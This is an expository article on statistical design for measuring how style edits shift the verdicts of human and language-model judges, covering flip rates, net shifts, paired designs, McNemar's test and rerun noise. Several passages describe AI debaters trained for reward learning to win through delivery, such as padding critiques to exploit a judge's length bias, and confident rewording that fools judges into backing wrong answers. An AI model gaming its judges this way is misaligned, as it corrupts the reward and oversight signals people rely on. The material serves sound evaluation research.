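# Statistical design for estimating how much a change of style shifts a judge's verdict

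## What a verdict shift is and what a study of it estimates

A verdict shift is the change in a judge's decision when someone alters the presentation of an answer but not its claims. The judge decides which of two written answers is better. Some judges are people, but many are now language models, which AI developers use to score benchmarks and to reward other models during training. A judge should go by what the answers claim, but wording, tone, length and layout can also sway the decision.

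A hypothetical judge compares two answers to the question of what happens to a person's hair and fingernails after death. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one is that they keep growing. When both are worded plainly, the judge picks the correct answer. Someone then rewrites the wrong answer as "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." The rewrite adds no evidence, yet the judge now picks the wrong answer. The question and the confident wording come from *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, in which Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite wrong answers in a tone of expert certainty, keep the core claim and add no citations.

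Such a change of sides matters a good deal when a judge has to settle a debate between AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise answers they could not check unaided. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving et al. said that only experiments could settle whether this holds in a given setting. Training rewards debaters for winning, so if delivery wins debates, they learn to work on their delivery and the verdict becomes a poor signal of truth.

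Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, which the researchers attributed to the judge's bias towards length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Style can also shift the verdicts of human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 participants debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical rewriting of one side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

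From here on, an item is one question together with the answers or arguments to be compared, and the judge is the person or model that compares them. The verdict is the judge's choice between two answers, unless the text specifies a score or a probability. A style edit, which many papers call a stylistic perturbation, is a change to wording, tone, length or format that is meant to leave the content unchanged.

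### The two potential verdicts

Y(0) is a judge's verdict on the original version of an item, and Y(1) is the same judge's verdict on the edited version. Each equals 1 if the judge picks the answer that the edit targets and 0 if it picks the other. In the fingernail example, Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1. Statisticians call these potential verdicts because both are well defined even when a study observes only one of them. The effect of the edit on that item is Y(1) − Y(0), which can be +1, 0 or −1.

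In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested machine judges with the same before-and-after comparison. Some tests lack half of this comparison. Yin and colleagues report that Google's Gemma 4 26B chose correctly on 92.8% of their confident-tone items and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 99.0%. Gemma therefore erred on 7.2% of them, but we can't tell how many of those errors the tone caused without its verdicts on the same answers in plain wording. It might, for example, have chosen the myth about fingernails in plain wording too.

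With both verdicts in hand for n items, count the items on which the judge moved towards the edited answer (call this number a) and those on which the judge moved away from it (b). Two summaries follow:

flip rate = (a + b) / n

net shift = (a − b) / n

The flip rate counts every change, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel in the net shift. Ten items are enough to show how much the two can differ.

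| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(1) − Y(0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

This judge changes its verdict on four out of ten items, a flip rate of 40%. Two changes favour the edited answer and two go against it, so the judge picks that answer five times both before and after the edit, and the net shift is zero. If all four changes had favoured the edited answer, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the net shift would be +40 points.

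Whether the net shift or the flip rate matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. A debater choosing one style for every debate gains nothing from an edit with zero net shift. Someone relying on a single verdict needs to consider the flip rate, though part of it may be chance, since a model can change its verdict when given the same prompt twice.

Real judges produce both patterns. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested, on models that are now old, how inserting hedges such as "I'm not sure" affects a judge's choice of which of two answers is correct. When both answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 22.1% of items, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because 12.0% went from wrong to right and 10.1% from right to wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the model changed 30.8% of its verdicts, nearly all of them against the hedged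 answer. The flip rates look broadly similar, but only the second edit put one answer at a heavy disadvantage.

Studies define the direction of a shift differently. The net shift as defined here counts movement towards the edited answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which put judges under conversational pressure to reconsider, counts movement towards or away from the correct answer, and reports that 56–63% of changes were for the worse at the first five levels of pressure and 70% at the sixth. These measures can give different results. If an experimenter edits the right answer in half the items and the wrong answer in the other half, the edit can shift verdicts strongly towards the edited side without changing overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced their debates this way, so their 8.6 points measure the effect of the rhetoric, whichever side used it.

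Counting shifts is more complicated when the judge may also decline to choose. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a test of judges on noisy text, allows the verdicts A, B and none, and separates changes from none to a side, from a side to none, and from one side to the other. Its flip rate combines all three and measures only stability, so a judge whose verdicts are wrong but never change gets a perfect score.

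The net shift equals the share of verdicts for the targeted answer after the edit minus the share before it, so a study can estimate it from two totals even if no judge saw both versions. Those totals don't determine the flip rate, which depends on how each judge's verdict before the edit relates to the same judge's verdict after it. If a share p₀ picks the targeted answer before the edit and a share p₁ after it, the flip rate can lie anywhere between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁. In the detective-story study, each participant read a single debate. If half of them would have sided with the edited party without the edit, a net shift of 8.6 points is compatible with any flip rate from 8.6% to 91.4%.

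### Choices, scores and probabilities

A debate has to have a winner, so its natural outcome is a two-way choice, but that choice doesn't show how sure the judge was. An edit that lowers the judge's probability for the better answer from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the verdict unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the verdict. Flip rates therefore depend on how evenly matched the answers are as well as on the judge. Ye and colleagues found larger effects on preference data than on factual questions, and suggest this is because the quality gaps in the preference data are smaller.

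A forced choice can also make a close call look like a clear one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of deliberately well-matched answers. When the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners when asked to choose.

Bounded scores, typically 1 to 10, can show shifts that do not reverse a decision. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same under any edit that preserves content. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered the mean score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). The effect varied widely by cue. On Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered its score by 1.56 points on average,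 while a gloomier emotional tone, which unlike the note is a style edit, lowered it by 0.07.

Opposite shifts cancel in a mean score, just as they do in a net shift. In that study, a note claiming careful revision raised Llama's mean score on all nine benchmarks and a note of majority approval lowered it on all nine, so an average over the two would understate both effects. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to rise. Yagubyan's answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a flattering edit could raise them only slightly. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by instructing judges to score strictly, which lowered the mean from about 8.5 to about 5.5. The penalties for unfavourable cues persisted.

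A reader also cannot compare flip rates across formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant but attractive features to answers and found that about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% when the judge scored answers one at a time. In *Jagged Judges*, at most levels of pressure, a single turn overturned two-way verdicts three to four times as often as graded ones. Part of that gap may come from how flips are counted, because a graded verdict can move one step without crossing the threshold for a flip.

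Probabilities reveal the most, including shifts that leave the decision unchanged. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) looked only at such cases and found that the probabilities moved by an average of 2.9 to 9.0 percentage points in specialised decision models, depending on the intervention, and by 6.1 to 15.8 in the backbone models. Planted wrong judgments and conflicting descriptions had the largest effects, but changes to surface presentation also had an effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the study closest to the fingernail example, made one candidate answer more assertive. This shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline judging procedure and by no more than 0.02 under the most resistant one.

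A probability shift needs a scale for comparison. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares the mean shift with a noise floor, which is how far the probability moves when the same prompt is repeated. It also checks whether the judge's probabilities match how often it is right. When a model reports no probability, repeated votes can substitute for one. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate and used the share of votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight counted as 0.75.

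### Which items and judges the estimate describes

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate, and careful researchers name it before collecting data. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) defined its estimand in advance as the flip rate beyond what reruns of the identical prompt produce, and preregistered 5% as the level that would matter in practice.

Naming the quantity does not specify whose verdicts it covers. The 40% in the ten-item table describes ten items and one judge exactly, so there is nothing to estimate. The figure becomes an uncertain estimate when the items represent all questions of their kind, or the judge represents a population of judges. Generalising to both populations at once requires a model that lets items and judges vary.

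The detective-story study recruited 369 participants online, and its statistics treat them as a sample. Its debates came from only four stories. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the edited side and none away from it; otherwise they generated it again. Their 8.6-point shift therefore comes from edits that had already moved at least one model judge. An edit picked at random would probably shift verdicts less, and the effect might be different in debates about science or policy.

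### Intervals, p-values and power

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the pooled effect of 8.6 points, the interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2, so the data fit a small shift of 2.9 points about as well as a shift of 14.2 points, or about one verdict in seven.

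The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce data at least this far from no effect if the edit had no effect. Here p = .002, or about twice in a thousand studies. The p-value is not the probability that the edit does nothing, and it does not show whether a shift is large enough to matter.

A false positive is a finding of a shift where none exists. If researchers call a result significant when p is below .05, about 5% of their tests of edits that have no effect will give false positives. The test has to suit the design, so a study in which the same judge gives verdicts on both the original and the restyled version needs a paired test.

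The pooled result above combines four kinds of rewriting: anchoring on an early claim, fallacious reasoning, jargon and length. Their separate estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all towards the edited side, and none was significant. Length came closest to significance, at 11.1 points with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3. That interval is twice as wide as the pooled one because only about a quarter of the judges of edited debates saw that kind of edit. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. A rough calculation from the interval's width suggests that the power to detect a length effect of 8.6 points was only about 30%, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that length is harmless. A test of whether the four effects differ gave p = .956, so the data cannot rank the edits either.

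## Comparing each item with its own edited version

The most direct way to estimate a net shift is to give the same judge both versions of every item and compare the two verdicts. Suppose a researcher does this with 500 items, and the judge picks the answer to be edited on half of them before the edit. After the edit, the verdict moves towards that answer on 40 items and away from it on 20. The flip rate is 60/500, or 12%, and the net shift is (40 − 20)/500, or 4 percentage points.

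| | Targeted answer after the edit | Other answer after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted answer before the edit | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Other answer before the edit | 40 | 210 | 250 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

### What pairing gains

Items vary in how strong the targeted answer is. In some, it is so clearly right or wrong that no wording would change the verdict, while in others the two answers are close. If the researcher used 500 items for the original wording and a different 500 for the edited wording, the second batch might contain more strong answers by chance, and the difference would look like an effect of style. When the judge sees each item in both versions, the strength of the answer affects both verdicts and cancels in Y(1) − Y(0).

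The variance of the estimated net shift shows how much comparing each item with its own edited version improves precision. As before, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of verdicts for the targeted answer before and after the edit, and n is the number of items in each condition.

unpaired variance = [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n

paired variance = [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2c] / n = [flip rate − (net shift)²] / n

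Here c is the covariance of the two verdicts, which is the share of items on which the judge picks the targeted answer both times, minus p₀p₁. It is positive when targeted answers that win in one version also tend to win in the other. In the example, c = 0.46 − 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.19.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, which is 1.5 points for the paired design and 3.2 points for the unpaired one. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 verdicts in each study and an estimated shift of 4 points, the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points for the paired design and from about −2 to 10 for the unpaired one. The unpaired interval includes zero, so that study can't rule out that the edit has no effect. It would need about 2,100 items in each condition to match the paired study's precision.

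The gain from pairing depends on r, the correlation between the two verdicts. If p₀ and p₁ are similar, the paired variance is roughly the unpaired variance multiplied by 1 − r. Dividing the flip rate by the rate that two unrelated verdicts would produce gives this factor. When both shares are near 50%, unrelated verdicts would differ on half of the items, so a 12% flip rate leaves about 24% of the variance and a 40% flip rate leaves 80%. When both shares are near 95%, unrelated verdicts would differ on only 9.5% of items, so a 9% flip rate means almost no gain.

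Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same result for two models that answer the same questions, and recommends the paired analysis whenever it is practical. (In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing removes a third of the variance, but the formula gives a half.) In the derivation, each score is the average for that question plus random variation from one run to the next. Pairing can't remove the random variation, because only the question averages can be correlated. It therefore helps less with a judge that often gives different verdicts on an identical prompt than with a stable one.

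Pairing makes the estimate more precise without changing its value, because the net shift is still the difference between two totals. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, point this out for image classifiers tested on clean and corrupted pictures. The paired variance, however, depends on which verdicts came from the same item. If a paper reports only that the share of positive verdicts rose from 50% to 54%, readers can't work out the narrower confidence interval that pairing gives, so researchers should publish either the paired verdicts or the four inner cells of the two-by-two table that counts them.

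The calculation assumes that seeing one version doesn't affect the judge's verdict on the other. That is reasonable for a model that starts each call with an empty context, but a person may remember the first version.

### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for paired two-way choices is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. With a verdicts moving towards the edited answer and b moving away,

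McNemar statistic = (a − b)² / (a + b)

In the example, the statistic is 20²/60 = 6.67, which gives p = .0098 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The formula omits the 440 items with unchanged verdicts because the test uses only the direction of the changes. If the edit favours neither answer, each discordant pair (an item whose verdict differs between the versions) is equally likely to have moved either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the probability that 60 such tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20.

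Items whose verdict does not change affect the estimated size of the shift, but not McNemar's test. If the researcher had needed 5,000 items to find the same 40 changes in one direction and 20 in the other, the statistic would still be 6.67 and the p-value about .01. But the net shift would be only 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.7. A report that gives the p-value from McNemar's test should therefore also give the net shift and its interval.

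The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when few verdicts change. An appendix to *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the binomial distribution instead when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs. The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. It guarantees a false-positive rate of no more than 5%, but with few discordant pairs the possible p-values are far apart, so the true rate is usually well below 5%.

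Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the false-positive rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate hardly rose above 3% even with 100 pairs, so it misses real effects that other versions would find. The plain McNemar test's rate often exceeded 5%, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The rate for the mid-p test, a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value, never exceeded 5%. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The p-value was .033 with the plain test, .035 with mid-p and .053 with the exact test.

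Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test for any situation, and the plain test for researchers who accept slightly too many false positives. They advise against the exact test, so the only reason to use it is a need for its strict limit on the false positive rate. In the example with 40 and 20 changes, the p-value is .0098 on the plain test, .0099 on the mid-p test and .0135 on the exact test, so the choice hardly matters. With four or fewer discordant pairs, neither the exact nor the mid-p test can give a p-value below .05, even if every change goes in the same direction.

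### When changes cancel

McNemar's test detects only a difference between the numbers of verdicts that move in each direction. If 30 verdicts had moved towards the edited answer and 30 away from it, the flip rate would still be 12%, but the test statistic would be zero. It would also be zero if 200 had moved each way, even though the edit would have changed 80% of the verdicts.

Large changes that cancel out do occur in practice. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether different judging procedures brought five models' verdicts closer to human preferences on 400 pairs of answers. Under the most elaborate procedure, GPT-4o got 39 items wrong that it had previously judged correctly, and 42 right that it had previously judged incorrectly. About a fifth of its verdicts changed, but its agreement with people rose by less than a percentage point (p = .82). Under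 the same procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 got 23 items newly wrong and 69 newly right. Only slightly more of its verdicts changed than GPT-4o's, but its agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes tests in which models answered multiple-choice science questions before and after small wording changes. Swapping in easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged.

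The flip rate should therefore be reported alongside the net shift, although it also includes flips that happen by chance or that any rewording would cause. For example, *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in a medical prompt altered a model's answers no more often than paraphrasing did.

### Intervals from resampled items

The interval from 1 to 7 points came from a formula. When no convenient formula exists, the bootstrap uses a computer to obtain an interval. In this example, the computer draws 500 items at random from the study's 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some items turn up several times and others not at all. It keeps each item's two verdicts together, calculates the net shift in the new sample, and repeats the process, typically 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which again runs from about 1 to 7 points.

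Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, since the formula gives the same result. It is useful for more complicated quantities, such as the difference between two flip rates, and for studies with several edited versions of each item. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tests emotional tone with 1,193 prompts made from only 150 items, most of which were rewritten in four tones for each of the two answers. When an item's two answers are close, the verdict tends to flip under several of the rewrites. The study therefore resamples whole items with all their versions, as does *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*.

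Treating such verdicts as independent makes the interval too narrow, sometimes much too narrow. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points when all questions were treated as unrelated and 1.34 points when they were grouped by passage. Verdicts on debates about the same story or on rewrites of the same answer should be grouped in the same way.

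Every resample uses the same judge, so the interval doesn't apply to other judges. The example's interval of about 9% to 15% is entirely above zero, but that means little, because a flip rate can't be negative and any judge that sometimes answers at random will have a positive one.

### Ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts

Many judges are also allowed to call a tie, which the two-by-two table can't record. One solution is to count a verdict for the targeted answer as 1, a tie as ½ and a verdict for the other answer as 0. The net shift is then the average change per item, and its interval comes from the spread of those changes or from a bootstrap. Discarding ties would hide some effects completely. If an edit turned 30 wins into ties, the targeted answer would have done worse on all 30 items, but the analysis would include none of them.

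A procedure that produces more ties may have made the judge fairer or merely less discerning. Researchers need two kinds of item to find out which, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates them into pairs of equivalent answers and pairs with a moderate difference in quality. A tie on equivalent answers suggests that the judge resisted a superficial cue, while a tie on unequal answers means that it missed a real difference.

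Refusals and outputs from which a program can't extract a verdict are different from ties. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to reworded prompts, records verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs separately. If refusals counted as a third kind of verdict, a judge that refused every prompt would get a perfect score for consistency. The benchmark measures consistency on pairs where both prompts produced a verdict, and also reports how often a rewording changed whether the judge refused.

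Researchers disagree about what to do with an unreadable output. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) never fills in a missing verdict, and drops the prompt from every comparison involving a condition in which its output was invalid. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, resends the prompt once and, if that fails, records a tie, aiming to avoid systematic bias. In a paired study, however, that tie would count as a half-step change from the judge's verdict on the other version, even though the judge never declared a tie.

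Leaving the item out is safer if the edit has nothing to do with why the verdict is missing, but the two may be related. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge gave usable results on all 80 prompts with the answers in one order, but with the order reversed, its output on one prompt was unreadable in all ten runs. The problem was more serious in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons after rewordings that should have made no difference. Its flip rate beyond reruns was 7.6% without those comparisons and 26.6% with all of them counted as flips.

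Reporting both extremes, as that study does, shows how much the result depends on the missing verdicts. Suppose the 500-item study had included 20 more items with no readable verdict after the edit, and the judge had originally picked the targeted answer on ten of them. At worst, all ten would have moved away, giving 40 changes towards the targeted answer and 30 away, a net shift of 1.9 points (p = .23). At best, the other ten items would have moved towards it, for a net shift of 5.8 points. Missing verdicts on fewer than 4% of the items could therefore put the finding in doubt.

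### The CALM benchmark

Paired tests of machine judges usually follow the template of CALM, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?*. A judge first compares two answers to a question. Then either another model alters one of the answers or the researchers add a sentence to the instructions, and the judge compares the answers again. The judge also sees the unaltered prompt a second time. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration, or one minus the flip rate.

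CALM covers twelve suspected biases, but most of its alterations concern something other than style, such as invented citations or claims about what most people prefer. The clearest style edits make an answer longer or more emotional. Ye and colleagues tested these on mathematics and science questions, for which GPT-4-Turbo had written a better and a worse answer. Across six judges, all from 2024 or earlier, lengthening an answer changed 2% to 12% of verdicts (robustness rates of 0.88 to 0.98), and making it more emotional changed 20% to 35% (0.65 to 0.80). Sending the same prompt again changed at most 3%.

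The robustness rate does not show which way the verdicts moved, so Ye and colleagues had to look at accuracy. They found that an emotional rewrite tended to lower accuracy when applied to the better answer and raise it when applied to the worse one. The judges seem to have penalised emotional language in either answer. Measuring the net shift towards or away from the edited answer would have shown this directly.

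*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated nine of CALM's tests in October 2026 and corrected two weaknesses in the design. CALM's data always put the better answer first, so a judge that preferred the first answer would have looked accurate. The new study put the better answer first in half of the items. CALM also attached several cues only to the worse answer, so disliking the cue could not lead a judge to choose the wrong answer.

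The new study therefore lengthened the better answer as well, and this biased all five of the language-model judges from 2026, which mark down padded answers. CALM's original design, which lengthened only the worse answer, would have made this bias look like robustness. Invented citations show the same problem in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The typical model avoided the answer with the citation, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

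### Putting both versions side by side

Soumik also measured the effect of style by showing the judge two versions of the same answer in one prompt. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The judge could choose either version or call a tie, and an unbiased judge should always call a tie.

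The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.76 could mean that the judge chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%, or that it chose markdown 76% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Among these models from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. In the original set of 225 pairs, which also covered other biases, the markdown version always came first. Soumik later enlarged the set to 375 pairs, including a copy of each style pair in the opposite order, and the scores above are averages over both orders.

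These scores are neither flip rates nor net shifts. The two versions are as evenly matched as answers can be, so even a slight preference for one format can decide the verdict. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in the score. GPT-4o's 0.10 is the average of 0.40 for factual questions, 0.35 each for mathematics and for following instructions, −0.15 for programming and −0.45 for creative writing. Each of these five figures is based on only 20 comparisons.

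A preference for markdown might be reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, and they agreed with each other on barely half of the pairs.

### Edits that should change the verdict

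A judge that never changes its verdict has a flip rate of zero under every style edit. The judge might be unaffected by style, or its verdicts might not depend on the answers at all. A paired test can distinguish these cases only if it also includes content edits that should change the verdict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, where doctors had written criteria for a good reply. For each of 500 conversations, a language model wrote one reply that met one of the criteria and another that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, then decided separately whether each reply met the criterion. There were 493 valid pairs.

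| Outcome | Pairs | Share | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes as it should | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Verdict changes the wrong way | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Judge passes both replies | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Judge fails both replies | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

The judge gave the same verdict on both replies in 44% of the pairs, even though they differed in the very thing it had to assess. McNemar's statistic for the 186 and 88 changes is 35, which is very strong evidence that the content had some effect. But the effect was weak, and the judge was right about both replies in only 38% of pairs. Flaws in the replies may explain some of the failures, since another small model wrote them, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

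In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. In 82% of cases for the first model, the judge decided that the reply met neither the criterion nor its opposite. A judge that rejects replies this often would probably also have a low flip rate under a style edit, so it would look robust in a study that used only style edits.

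*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests both edits that change a written safety policy's meaning and edits that change only its wording. Its judges read a record of what an AI agent did and decide whether the agent complied with the policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond what reruns produced. The largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient, but rewording the policy produced no changes beyond those seen in reruns. Its response to the lenient policy rules out the possibility that it was unaffected by rewording because it ignored the policy.

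## Sending the same prompt again to measure chance flips

A language model can return different verdicts on the same prompt, so some of the flips that follow an edit would have happened without it. These chance flips move verdicts towards the edited answer about as often as away from it, so they tend to cancel in the net shift but inflate the flip rate. To measure them, researchers send the unedited prompt at least twice and count how often the verdict changes.

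The verdicts vary partly because a language model draws each next piece of text at random from its likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely continuation and so repeat itself exactly, but its verdicts still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* names some probable causes, which it does not test: rounding errors that depend on which other requests the hardware is processing, and differences between the machines that serve the model.

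### Ten runs at temperature zero

That study sent every prompt ten times to four judges at temperature zero. Each prompt paired an answer from one of ten models with a fixed reference answer, giving 5,000 comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows how often two runs on the same comparison disagreed.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
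| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini, the study's main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. For the other judges, 34% to 40% of pairs disagreed on the items where their verdicts varied, so the judges differed mainly in how many such items they had.

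Ten runs of the same prompt form 45 pairs. If one run gives a different verdict from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs differ (20%), and if the runs split five to five, 25 pairs differ (56%). Only 26% of the comparisons on which Gemini's verdict varied had a single differing run, so most of them look like close calls rather than firm verdicts with an occasional flip.

The true flip rates may be higher, because a provider can store a response and return it when the same prompt arrives again, which makes a judge look more stable than it is. The study didn't prevent this, so stored responses may explain part of Haiku's near-perfect consistency. Adding a different random string to each prompt would prevent it, but would also change the prompt slightly. *Jagged Judges* runs the check both ways, with ten identical prompts and ten that each contain a different string of 64 random characters.

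Gemini's chance flips had little effect on its totals. In all ten runs, the same models beat the reference answers and the same five models ranked highest. So a judge can be unreliable on single verdicts and still give a dependable average over hundreds of them.

### Fifty runs on closely matched answers

Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge each of the 29 well-matched pairs fifty times at temperature 1. The average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9% respectively, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because verdicts were fairly stable on most pairs and close to a coin toss on a few. For each judge, eight pairs had a flip rate above 20%, and the highest rates were 46% and 56%. At temperature zero the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, although GPT-4.1-mini still reached 50% on one pair.

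These figures are not pure chance flip rates, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict simply because the order changed.

Taking the majority verdict of several runs makes the result more stable. A single run matched the majority verdict of all fifty runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and of eleven runs to 95%. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

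### Different definitions of a flip rate

The two studies use the term "flip rate" for different quantities. Suppose a judge sees one item ten times and picks answer A seven times and B three times. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs outside the majority, which is 30%. The flip rate in *Pinned and Still Unstable* is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 21 out of 45, or 47%.

With two possible verdicts, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is one to two times the share of runs outside the majority. Yagubyan's overall average of 13.6% outside the majority therefore means that two runs would disagree on 14% to 27% of items. Yagubyan's interpretation, that about one verdict in seven would change on a re-run, is at the bottom of that range. The 56% for one pair is possible only because the judge could also call a tie, so its most common verdict came up in 44% of runs.

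Other studies report how often all runs agree. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. In each remaining case, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so the disagreement rate between pairs was at least 26%. The share of items on which all runs agree falls as the number of runs grows, because each extra run is another chance for a different judgment.

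The chance flip rate here is the share of items on which two runs of the same prompt give different verdicts. It is directly comparable with the flip rate under an edit, which is also based on two verdicts per item.

A low chance flip rate doesn't make a judge accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models rate each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's ratings agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did.

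### From probabilities to flip rates

Suppose a judge picks answer A on a given item with probability p, independently in each run. Two runs disagree if the judge picks A and then B, which has probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, which has the same probability:

chance flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

| Probability of picking A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance flip rate | 50% | 42% | 18% | 9.5% | 2% |

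Even if a judge picks A nine times out of ten on the same prompt, its verdicts will differ in almost one pair of runs in five. This rate can't exceed 50% when there are two possible verdicts, or 67% when the judge can also call a tie.

A study's chance flip rate is the average of 2p(1 − p) over its items, where p is the probability that the judge picks A on a given item. Two judges with the same overall share of verdicts for A can have different rates, even if both pick A half of the time. The rate is zero for a judge that always picks A on half of the items and always picks B on the rest, and 50% for a judge that picks at random on every item.

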